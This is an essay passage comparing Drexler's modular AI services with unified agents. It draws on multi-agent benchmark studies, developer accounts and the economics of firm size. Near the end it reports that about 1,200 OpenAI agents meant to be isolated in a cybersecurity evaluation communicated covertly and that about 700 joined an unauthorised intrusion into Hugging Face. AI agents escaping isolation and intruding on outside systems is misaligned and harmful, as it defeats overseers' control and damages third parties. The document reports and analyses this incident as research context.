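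How many failures an open agency could tolerate depends, as with voting, on whether its models fail independently. If each critic misses one harmful plan in ten, two critics with unrelated weaknesses would both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of one model with the same weaknesses would both miss close to one in ten. Filling every role with the best available model is the simplest way to make an open agency competitive, but it also makes shared weaknesses likely.

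The open agency also needs plans that people can read. Drexler wrote that "Plans are not Transformer activations", meaning the numbers a language model computes internally, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In the system that Zou and colleagues built two years later, the planner passes such numbers to the critic. The experiment doesn't refute Drexler, because it tested the system on short questions and not on large tasks such as running a factory. It does show that requiring written plans can slow a system down. A developer who requires them may give up a fourfold increase in speed, and has to believe that being able to inspect the plans is worth the lost speed.

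Drexler accepted that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow jobs with quick decisions, such as driving or playing a board game. He recommended the open agency for work like building a factory or developing a drug, which takes several years, so a day spent comparing plans is a short delay. Some readers thought this left out the most dangerous case, a hostile AI system attacking a computer network. A defender that had to collect proposals and criticisms might respond too late, so these readers expected people to build faster unified agents.

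Ngo expected the same pressure in ordinary business. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no commercial reason to keep them. Ngo predicted that companies would then consolidate narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats people discussed.

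## How do multi-agent systems compare with single agents in experiments?

Developers of AI research and programming tools already have to choose between one agent and several. In a typical multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides a job among several model instances, each with its own context (the text it can consider at one time). Since 2025, researchers have compared many such systems with single agents on the same tasks.

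These experiments test only part of Drexler's model. Most of the teams are copies of one general model with different instructions, so they lack the separately developed skills that Drexler, writing in 2019, expected services to have. They are closer to his later open agency proposal, in which a general model can fill every role. The experiments do measure the time, computation and information lost when separate parts work together. If a team of copies does worse than a single copy, separate services would need some other advantage, such as specialist training, to compensate.

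### Why the budgets have to match

Five agents that debate a question for three rounds call the model 15 times, while a single agent can answer with one call. If the team does better, the reason could be the debate or the 14 extra calls. A single agent can use extra calls without debate by answering the question many times from scratch and taking the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers would cost as much as a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each agent reads the others' latest answers. If the answer makes up a fraction r of the tokens in one ordinary call, the debate costs as much as this number of separate answers:

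KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23 answers. For ten agents, it is 30 + 36 = 66. Doubling the number of agents nearly triples the total because every agent has to read every other agent's answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. The studies included 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the researchers had also tested repeated answers from one model. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared against the repeated answers, though most of those 53 leads over a single answer were small enough to have been chance.

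In one of the nine studies, five copies of a model debated questions, across 14 pairings of a model and a test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%. A vote on the debaters' first answers, given before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. Since the vote did better with less computation, there is no reason to credit the debate with the improvement over a single answer. To show that debating helps, researchers would have to find that it beats an alternative that uses at least as much computation.

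Six of the nine studies were sceptical re-tests of multi-agent methods, so these results don't tell us how often teams help in general.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each question required linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. They tested four models and five team designs. In the chain design, a planner divides the question into steps, several agents work through them in turn, and another agent combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before a third gives the final answer.

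The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A hundred tokens was too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent led on average, but at the largest budgets its lead over the debate was less than a point. The chain stayed three to four points behind from 1,000 tokens upwards. The token limit didn't count the text that agents read from one another, so the teams probably used more computation in total.

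Tran and Kiela also prove that passing messages can't improve on the best possible answer from the full text, because information left out of a message can't be recovered from it. A single agent with the full text could always write the same message to itself.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, which real models don't do. To test the effect of this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that one of the models received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the chain did clearly better. Breaking the work into steps apparently helped the chain separate the useful text from the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences to undamaged text did not put the chain ahead.

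Each design also answered some questions that the other got wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also strayed from the question. Neither system answered more than 33% of the questions correctly, while a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have reached 39%.

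Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, made a similar comparison on tasks that require actions. A planner, an executor and a critic worked together in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The researchers used an automated search to improve the instructions for each role, and allowed the same total number of model calls to improve the team as to improve a single agent. On 134 new tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of only two tasks. The team needed 32 calls per task and the single agent 18.

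The search had written useful instructions only for the executor and left the planner's and critic's instructions blank. Both roles still ran with their default behaviour, but the critic never changed what the executor did. A more capable model might have changed this, since Dylan and colleagues used a fairly small one with 7 billion parameters. The multi-agent team was also at a disadvantage during the search because each of its attempts used more of the budget. When the researchers did not count the extra calls against the budget, the team and the single agent tied at 73.9%.

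Services with different training should make different mistakes, a benefit that copies of one model can't provide. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different developers. Their errors were less alike than those of two copies, but voting became only 0.3 percentage points more accurate. This was a side experiment on 250 questions, so it is weak evidence about specialists with very different skills.

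### When each agent has part of the information

Drexler wanted to control what each service knows, so services often have to combine information that none of them has in full. *PACE* tests this directly with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which had to choose the best of four candidates. All five copies saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of these.

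A single agent that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Five agents debating with partial information used 23,604 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The agents mostly failed to share what they knew, and every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. Most agents initially favoured the wrong candidate, and an agent almost never switched when the other four agreed with it. A larger reasoning model did even worse in a smaller test, where it answered every question correctly with full information but none when the information was split between agents. Private reasoning made up 94% of its text, so the other agents had little to read.

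More capable models would probably share information better. A designer could also require each agent to list its private facts before the discussion starts, as the designer of a speech translator might add a field for tone. But the designer would have to know in advance which kinds of information matter.

### How the task changes the result

The comparisons above mostly used work that fits easily into one context. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried a wider range of tasks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

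- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and another step joins their reports without comparing them.
- *Centralised:* an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- *Decentralised:* the agents debate with one another.
- *Hybrid:* an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also contact one another.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks, followed by the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

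| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
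| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the change relative to a single agent was −0.3%. The gains in finance and the losses in Minecraft are too large to dismiss, but the small differences are weaker evidence. The command-line and software tests used only 20 tasks each, and picking the best of four team designs after seeing the results overstates how well teams perform.

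The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. The centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at its operations and the news, and none had to wait for the rest.

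Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total rounds of reasoning for the single agent and the teams, but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The centralised team that did so well in finance used almost four times as many, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. However, the same extra computation didn't help in Minecraft.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their averages fit this threshold only loosely. Some multi-agent teams improved results on the office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and most did not help with the command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time.

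A simple model from *PACE* explains why such a threshold could exist. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20% of the agents' wrong answers but also spoils 10% of their right ones. If half the answers are right at first, 55% will be right after one round. If 80% are right at first, only 76% will be right afterwards, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. The break-even point, where a round leaves accuracy unchanged, is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. A reliable outside check can raise it. For example, if tests reject every change that would break a program, discussion can't make a right answer wrong, and the break-even point rises to 100%.

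If such a threshold holds generally, discussion will become less useful on any given task as models improve, and teams will help mainly with the hardest tasks, much as in Shah's crossover.

Other work confirms that results depend heavily on the task. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reports mixed gains and losses for seven arrangements of GPT-4.1 across ten benchmarks. *CuriousTogether* (2026) compares results per token and finds single agents most efficient at answering factual and common-sense questions, but teams most efficient at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. However, dividing a score by the number of tokens used is a different test from comparing systems on equal budgets, because a mediocre answer that uses few tokens can score higher than a good one that uses many.

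### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, studied records of failed work. Its first version covered 150 tasks in five multi-agent frameworks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The study later grew to seven frameworks and, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), more than 1,600 annotated records. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives the approximate share of failures in each group.

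| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | Lost information, conflicting assumptions | 37% |
| Checking and finishing | Accepting bad work, stopping too early | 21% |

Only the middle group consists mainly of failures that require more than one agent. A single agent can also misread its instructions or stop too early, and these shares don't measure how often it would. Failures caused by poor design also count less against multi-agent systems than failures that come with any division of labour. However, the researchers tried giving agents clearer roles and better coordination, and found that these changes were not enough.

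*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions about medicine, programming, finance and other subjects. The discussions failed more often because agents left an error uncorrected or agreed on a wrong answer than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after agents had seen one another's replies. Sometimes the discussion suppressed a correct answer held by a minority of agents.

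In *PACE*, five agents that debated a set of difficult exam questions ended up unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often by the debate. This result also weakens the case for having services check one another, unless the checkers form their opinions separately.

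### What developers report

Commercial developers rarely publish equal-budget tests, but their accounts cover larger and more realistic jobs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a tool in which a lead agent sends several others to search for information at the same time. According to a summary by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tasks. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

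Anthropic estimates that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, according to a post in the user community of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. A multi-agent system therefore typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's test shows that several agents can be a practical way to use a large token budget, but it doesn't show that they are better than one agent with the same budget.

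One reason to use several agents is that a job may be too large for one context. Suppose a client wants a summary of 200 reports of 10,000 tokens each, two million tokens in total, and the model can read at most a million at once. Ten agents could each read 20 reports and write a 500-token note on each one, leaving the lead agent with 100,000 tokens of notes. This works well if an agent can tell what is important in a report without having seen the others. But if the client wants to know which reports contradict one another, there are 19,900 pairs to compare, and the notes may leave out the details that conflict. A single agent could also read the reports in batches and keep notes, but it would take longer and lose some of the same details.

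Anthropic also recommended teams for jobs with many complex tools, while Kim and colleagues found that coordination overhead hurt performance more as the number of tools grew. Both could be right if teams help when each agent needs only a few of the tools and do harm when every agent needs most of them.

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, gave nearly the opposite advice in the same month. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that most developers should avoid multi-agent systems. In his example, two agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One may draw a background in the style of a different game, while the other makes a bird that moves in the wrong way. Both agents made reasonable choices that don't fit together. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares the loss of information between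 agents to a game of telephone.

Agentic AI's *Cognition / Devin* summarises Yan's first principle as saying that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. That would help the bird match the background. But if ten agents each produce 20,000 tokens and all of them read everything, each must read 200,000 tokens, and the team loses much of the benefit of separate contexts. Sharing everything also gives up Drexler's control over what each part knows.

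LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has tried to reconcile these two positions, according to a summary by Plushcap. Tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that mainly involve writing, because two agents can read different pages without affecting each other, but two agents changing the same program can make incompatible decisions.

Cognition has since changed its advice. Yan (2026) revisited the question ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. The company's announcement, reproduced by traeai, said that Devin now used multiple agents in a few specific ways. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), the new rule is that extra agents can research or review, but only one should write.

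Large programming projects can sometimes be divided further than this rule suggests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of code and that Jarred Sumner, its creator, thought a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite it. Before coding began, he spent about three hours preparing with Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who called the work extremely sophisticated engineering, noted that it included trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in the new code.

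According to Sumner, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the new version of Bun since June 2026, and hardly anyone noticed any change apart from slightly faster startup. Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it uses the new version. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the project's success. Sumner's account also does not compare the result with that of a single agent doing the same work.

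A rewrite like this is unusually easy to divide among agents. The old program specifies what every part of the new one should do, so an agent translating one file has to guess much less about what the others are doing. Developers can also run the two versions and compare them. A program written from scratch has no earlier version to follow, so its parts are more likely to be mismatched, like the bird and the background.

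Even when work divides well, adding agents eventually becomes inefficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in software projects was lowest with about eight agents and then rose again, while total use kept growing. These figures cover only token use, so a larger team might still be worthwhile if it finished sooner or produced better software.

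### Training agents to coordinate

In most of these systems, people designed the roles and decided how the agents communicate. A critic of CAIS could say that this is the main weakness, and that a system should learn to organise its own work through end-to-end training.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a single agent that searched the web, read pages and reasoned about them over many steps. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) improved the whole process together. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, which Moonshot attributes almost entirely to this training. After training, the agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How End‑to‑End Reinforcement Learning Powers the Kimi‑Researcher AI Agent*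 contrasts this method with hand-designed workflows.

The improvement is large, but it is measured against the same agent before training. To find out whether one agent is better than a team, Moonshot would have had to give a team based on the same model a similar amount of training.

Moonshot next trained a model to coordinate other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents Agent Swarm, a system in which an orchestrator can create sub-agents, give them parts of a task and have them work at the same time. No one has to decide the division of labour in advance, because the orchestrator learns from experience when to delegate and what to ask for, but the sub-agents stay frozen during training.

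Moonshot froze the subagents because joint training is less stable and a wrong final answer doesn't show which part was at fault. Other developers train only a planner for the same reasons.

This design partly supports both sides of the debate. The orchestrator learns to coordinate from results, as the critics would expect, so people don't have to specify how to divide every task. The sub-agents still receive separate tasks and don't adapt to the orchestrator during training, which keeps them more separate from it than joint training would. But Moonshot froze the sub-agents to make training easier, so it may have little reason to keep them frozen if researchers find a reliable way to train the whole team together.

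## What does the debate about the size of firms say about AI services?

Companies had to choose between integrated and modular production long before AI developers faced a similar choice. A car maker can build its own engines or buy them from another company, and it pays for coordination either way. Economists have studied for nearly a century why some work happens inside firms and some between them, and Hanson thought people who worry about AI should make more use of their findings.

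### Hanson's comparison

In the debates about both firms and AI services, people expect many small units to merge into a few large ones whose inner workings outsiders can't see. Hanson observed that people worry much less about an economy of small firms, because the firms' actions seem more visible and competition restrains them. Drexler prefers separate services to one opaque agent for much the same reasons.

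Hanson had already argued against the idea that one small AI project might suddenly improve itself and take over the world, because he thought innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, where a lump is a set of tasks that one system can do together much more efficiently than several systems can do separately. Drexler's critics expect some very large lumps, but Hanson noted that they seem to agree with Drexler that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than what goes on inside them.

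Economists study such lumps as "make or buy" decisions. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it would be hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Hanson wrote that smaller firms tend to be more efficient when these reasons are absent, so most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thought many writers on AI risk were repeating two beginners' mistakes by overestimating how easy it is to build giant firms and to build large software systems without much structure.

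Peter McCluskey, a blogger who also reviewed Drexler's report, wondered whether people underestimate CAIS as they once underestimated markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. He had little confidence in this idea, since Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leading proponents of the agent picture, don't seem prone to underestimating markets. Hanson replied that two people's judgement was a poor test for a bias that could affect a whole field.

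In 1988 Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed "agoric" computing, in which programs own resources and trade with one another, and Hanson thought CAIS built on it. But Drexler's case doesn't depend on the comparison with firms. Tobias Baumann's *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2020) covers the main ideas without that comparison, and says only that people and AI systems both build broad abilities out of narrower ones.

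### Marx's argument for centralisation

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx made the prediction that Hanson mentions. He argued that companies compete by selling more cheaply, which they can do when each worker produces more. Since output per worker depends largely on the scale of production, he expected larger companies to beat smaller ones.

He distinguished between concentration, in which a capital grows by reinvesting its profits, and centralisation, in which existing capitals combine or one absorbs another. Centralisation is much faster. Marx thought the world would still have had no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to save enough to build them, whereas joint-stock companies raised the money almost at once. Credit also helps the largest firms by gathering savings from the whole of society for them to use.

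Meanwhile, the minimum investment needed to keep a business going rises. Small capitals crowd into the branches that large-scale industry hasn't fully taken over, where they compete fiercely and many fail. Centralisation within an industry would reach its limit when one owner held all its capital. Marx also mentioned an opposing tendency for capitals to split up, for example when a family divides its property.

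Shah's crossover follows a similar pattern, with structured systems increasingly limited to tasks that integrated ones can't yet do well. Both arguments focus much more on the advantages of scale or integration than on the disadvantages. Later economists explained why firms stop growing by pointing to the costs of running a large organisation.

### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

If prices can coordinate production, it isn't obvious why anyone needs managers. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A single employment contract replaces many of these, since the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

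This is most useful when buyers can't say in advance exactly what they will need. They can then agree on the general kind of work and decide the details later. Ngo expected separate services to do badly at the same kind of task, such as writing an essay whose argument changes along the way.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He suggested that as a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organise and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Both problems get worse when a firm's activities are very different from each other or far apart. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as using the market or having another firm organise it.

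Oliver Williamson later explained which exchanges are hardest to leave to a market. As *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) summarises his 1985 book, people can't foresee everything, and some will exploit whatever a contract leaves out. The danger is greatest when one side has invested in something useful only to the other side.

Suppose a developer spends £1 million training an inspection service that works only with one manufacturer's machines, for an agreed price of £1.2 million. If the contract is vague enough, the manufacturer can claim to be dissatisfied with the finished service and offer £300,000. The developer has no other buyer, so it loses less by accepting than by refusing. A developer who expects this won't start the work. Economists call this problem hold-up, and one way to avoid it is to put both sides under one owner. A fuser, the small network that connects two particular language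 models, is the same kind of investment because it is useless without both models. Companies whose systems are closely integrated therefore have a reason to merge.

Williamson also published a model of the limits of management in 1967, in which each level of a hierarchy carries out only part of what the level above intended. If each level carries out 90%, a firm with two levels below the top achieves 81% of what its leaders want, and a firm with six achieves 53%.

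Williamson later considered a way around the limits on firm size. A parent company could let each division run as a separate business and intervene only when this would bring a net gain. It would then always do at least as well as the separate businesses, and nothing would stop it from growing. Gwern's proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do has the same form, since an agent can always decline to act. Williamson thought real companies couldn't do this, because executives can't credibly promise to intervene only when it helps, and divisional managers have less reason to work for profits that head office can take away.

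Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about planning whole economies, but its argument also applies to large firms. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship has empty space this week, and the people who have this knowledge couldn't pass it all to a central planner. Prices let them act on what they know without reporting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

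A price is a very narrow interface. Its single number leaves out almost everything about the tin market, but users of tin need to know little more than how hard to economise. A transcript that omits tone carries far more information than a price, but still leaves out something the translator needs. An interface is inadequate when it leaves out information the receiver needs, and the amount of information it carries is by itself weak evidence of whether it does.

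### A make-or-buy example

An invented example shows how Coase's two costs work against each other. Doing a task in-house costs a firm 100, plus 2 for every task it already does, because its managers have more to keep track of. An outside supplier charges 95, but finding the supplier and agreeing a contract costs another 15, making 110. The firm's first task costs it 100, its second 102 and its fifth 108. A sixth would cost 110, the same as buying it, so the firm stops at five.

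| Change | Cost of buying a task | Cost of doing it in-house | Tasks in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 100, plus 2 per task already inside | 5 |
| Contracting costs halve | 102.5 | 100, plus 2 per task already inside | 2 |
| Management costs halve | 110 | 100, plus 1 per task already inside | 10 |
| Both halve | 102.5 | 100, plus 1 per task already inside | 3 |

Cheaper coordination can therefore make a firm larger or smaller. Coase made this point in a note about the telephone, which makes distant branches easier to manage but also distant suppliers easier to deal with. The telephone's effect on the size of firms depends on which of these costs it reduces more.

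When both costs halve, the firm shrinks because outside suppliers charge 95 for the work itself, which costs the firm 100. Contracting costs had been offsetting that advantage. If suppliers charged 105 instead, the firm would start with ten tasks and expand to 13 when both costs halved. If both costs fell to zero, the firm would buy everything at a price of 95 and do everything itself at a price of 105.

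The same reasoning limits how much Drexler's coordination reply can show. Better coordination removes one disadvantage of separate services, but similar technology may also make a large integrated system easier to run. If coordinating AI systems takes almost no effort, the outcome will depend mainly on whether specialists or a general system do the work better, which is the subject of the generality claim. Buyers may also pay more for parts they can inspect and replace, which would favor separate services just as a lower price would.

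### What has happened to firms

Firm sizes are extremely unequal, and no single best size has driven out the others across the economy as a whole. Robert Axtell, in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), found that the number of American firms with at least a given number of employees is roughly inversely proportional to that number, so firms with 1,000 or more workers are about a tenth as common as firms with 100 or more. If the pattern were exact, firms with 10 to 100 workers would employ about as many people in total as firms with 1,000 to 10,000.

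Corporate assets have nevertheless become more concentrated in the largest firms. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Those industries also tended to increase their output faster, which suggests that growing economies of scale, and not only market power, drove the rise.

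This record supports Marx more than Hanson's account of scholarly opinion would suggest. But after a century of rising concentration, the American economy is still far from having a single owner. The largest 1% of companies includes tens of thousands of firms, many of which compete with one another, and their share of the whole country's assets doesn't show that one firm dominates any particular industry.

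Information technology has both narrowed and widened the boundaries of firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 1994 that American industries that invested more in it had smaller firms a few years later. *The Headless Firm* (2026) mentions other research in which information technology led companies to decentralise, and a model in which cheaper communication makes organisations flatter. Kwon and his co-authors, however, found that heavy investment in information technology went together with concentration.

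In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard separated two effects of the on-board computers that many American trucks acquired between 1987 and 1997. Some features recorded how drivers treated the truck. These made companies more likely to carry goods in their own fleets, because they could supervise drivers better. Other features helped dispatchers locate trucks and match them with loads. These moved work towards independent haulage firms, which can combine the loads of many customers. As in the make-or-buy example, the computers reduced both a cost of management and a cost of using the market, and each reduction had the effect that Coase's theory predicts.

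### Copies that share a goal

AI could change the balance much more than on-board computers did, because the workers themselves would be different. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observed that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Employees hide their mistakes, managers compete for promotion, and head office pays people to check on both. If every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these costs would disappear, while the economies of scale would remain.

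Dai also expected gains from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes a part for £10 and sells it for £20, and another could earn an extra £15 by using it. The second company won't buy the part at that price, although a sale would create £5 of value. An organisation that ran both businesses could charge itself £10 and gain the £5. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy, and thought a country that arranged this might outcompete the rest. Bostrom had made part of the argument in *Superintelligence*, where he pointed out that an AI's modules need not have different preferences from the whole system.

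Dai considers this another reason to expect competition to replace CAIS with AGI. Shah had suggested, and Dai agreed, that services optimised for different tasks would probably have conflicts of interest. For example, a customer-support service rewarded for short calls could drive away buyers whom the sales service needs. But such a conflict comes from badly chosen targets, not from any ambition of the services. If one company owns both services, it can change the targets without merging them. Shah also pointed out that Dai's argument does not address what Shah considered the main argument for CAIS, that services seem easier to build than AGI.

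Shah's experience made him doubt that shared goals would be enough. He had struggled in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complex to understand, not because he felt at odds with its aims. Explaining such a plan would take effort even if everyone wanted it to succeed. Dai answered with an arrangement Hanson had once described, in which each division works like a separate company and a chief executive looks for rare opportunities to gain by coordinating them. This is the selective intervention that Williamson thought impossible, but his objections are much weaker if the divisional managers are AI copies that want what head office wants.

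Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai still had some doubts, because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. The answer about divisions also gives some support to Drexler's view, because a company made of nearly independent divisions is modular even if copies of one AI do all the work.

### A threshold for giant firms

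Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turned the idea of better-coordinated AI workers into an economic model. It separates competence, which is how well a worker does a job, from coordination, which is how well workers combine. In their introductory example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and an average coordination score of *c* produces this much per worker:

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

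The middle part represents the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. When *c* is below 1, the last part shrinks as the firm grows, because people have to keep track of more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when *m* equals 1.75/(1−c) − 1. The table applies these formulas to firms with a competence of 1.

| Coordination score | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size |
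|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Greater competence makes every worker more productive but leaves the best firm size unchanged, so smarter AI wouldn't by itself produce giant firms. Above a coordination score of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and a single firm can take over any market that is large enough. Imas and colleagues call this breaking the "Coasean ceiling". They stress that these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

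The formula also implies that coming close to the threshold isn't enough. With a score of 0.999, a firm of 50 workers produces 97% as much per worker as one of 1,749. The smaller firm could make up the remaining 3% with a modest advantage, such as better knowledge of local customers.

Imas and colleagues think today's AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating, and cite some of the same experiments on AI teams as critics of multi-agent systems do. They also cite Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in leading AI systems to coordination between agents, and most of the rest to single agents that can work on long tasks.

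In their model, a team of specialists can also beat a generalist. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers have the opposite scores. The firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores for the two, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder or a writer alone therefore has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 for both would beat every individual but lose to the team. Combining copies of that AI wouldn't help, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

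In the example, people have this advantage, but a set of different AI services could have it too. The advantage disappears once a general system scores above 5 on both skills, if costs and coordination are equal. The averages are also valid only if combining specialists' skills loses nothing beyond what the coordination score covers. Ngo would dispute that for work like his essay.

The argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* requires the copies to share their owner's goal, not just a goal with one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate and exchanged about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in coordination, because the agents acted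 on false shared beliefs and didn't carry out their tasks properly. But the agents did work together on a large scale, and an employer still has a serious management problem if its staff cooperate that well on something it never asked for.

### Cheaper contracts between separate firms

AI could also make it cheaper for separate companies to deal with one another. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents may soon be able to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep to them, all at very low cost. Coase used the costs of these tasks to explain why firms exist. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes almost as easily as it can ask one, and can bargain with many at once. In the make-or-buy example, cutting only these costs reduced the firm from five tasks to two.

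*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Customers have bought these bundles because connecting separate components and handling the errors between them cost more than the sellers' premium. If an agent can connect the components, customers will pay less for the parts of the bundle it can assemble cheaply and will spend mostly on the parts it can't. The result would look much like Drexler's collection of services.

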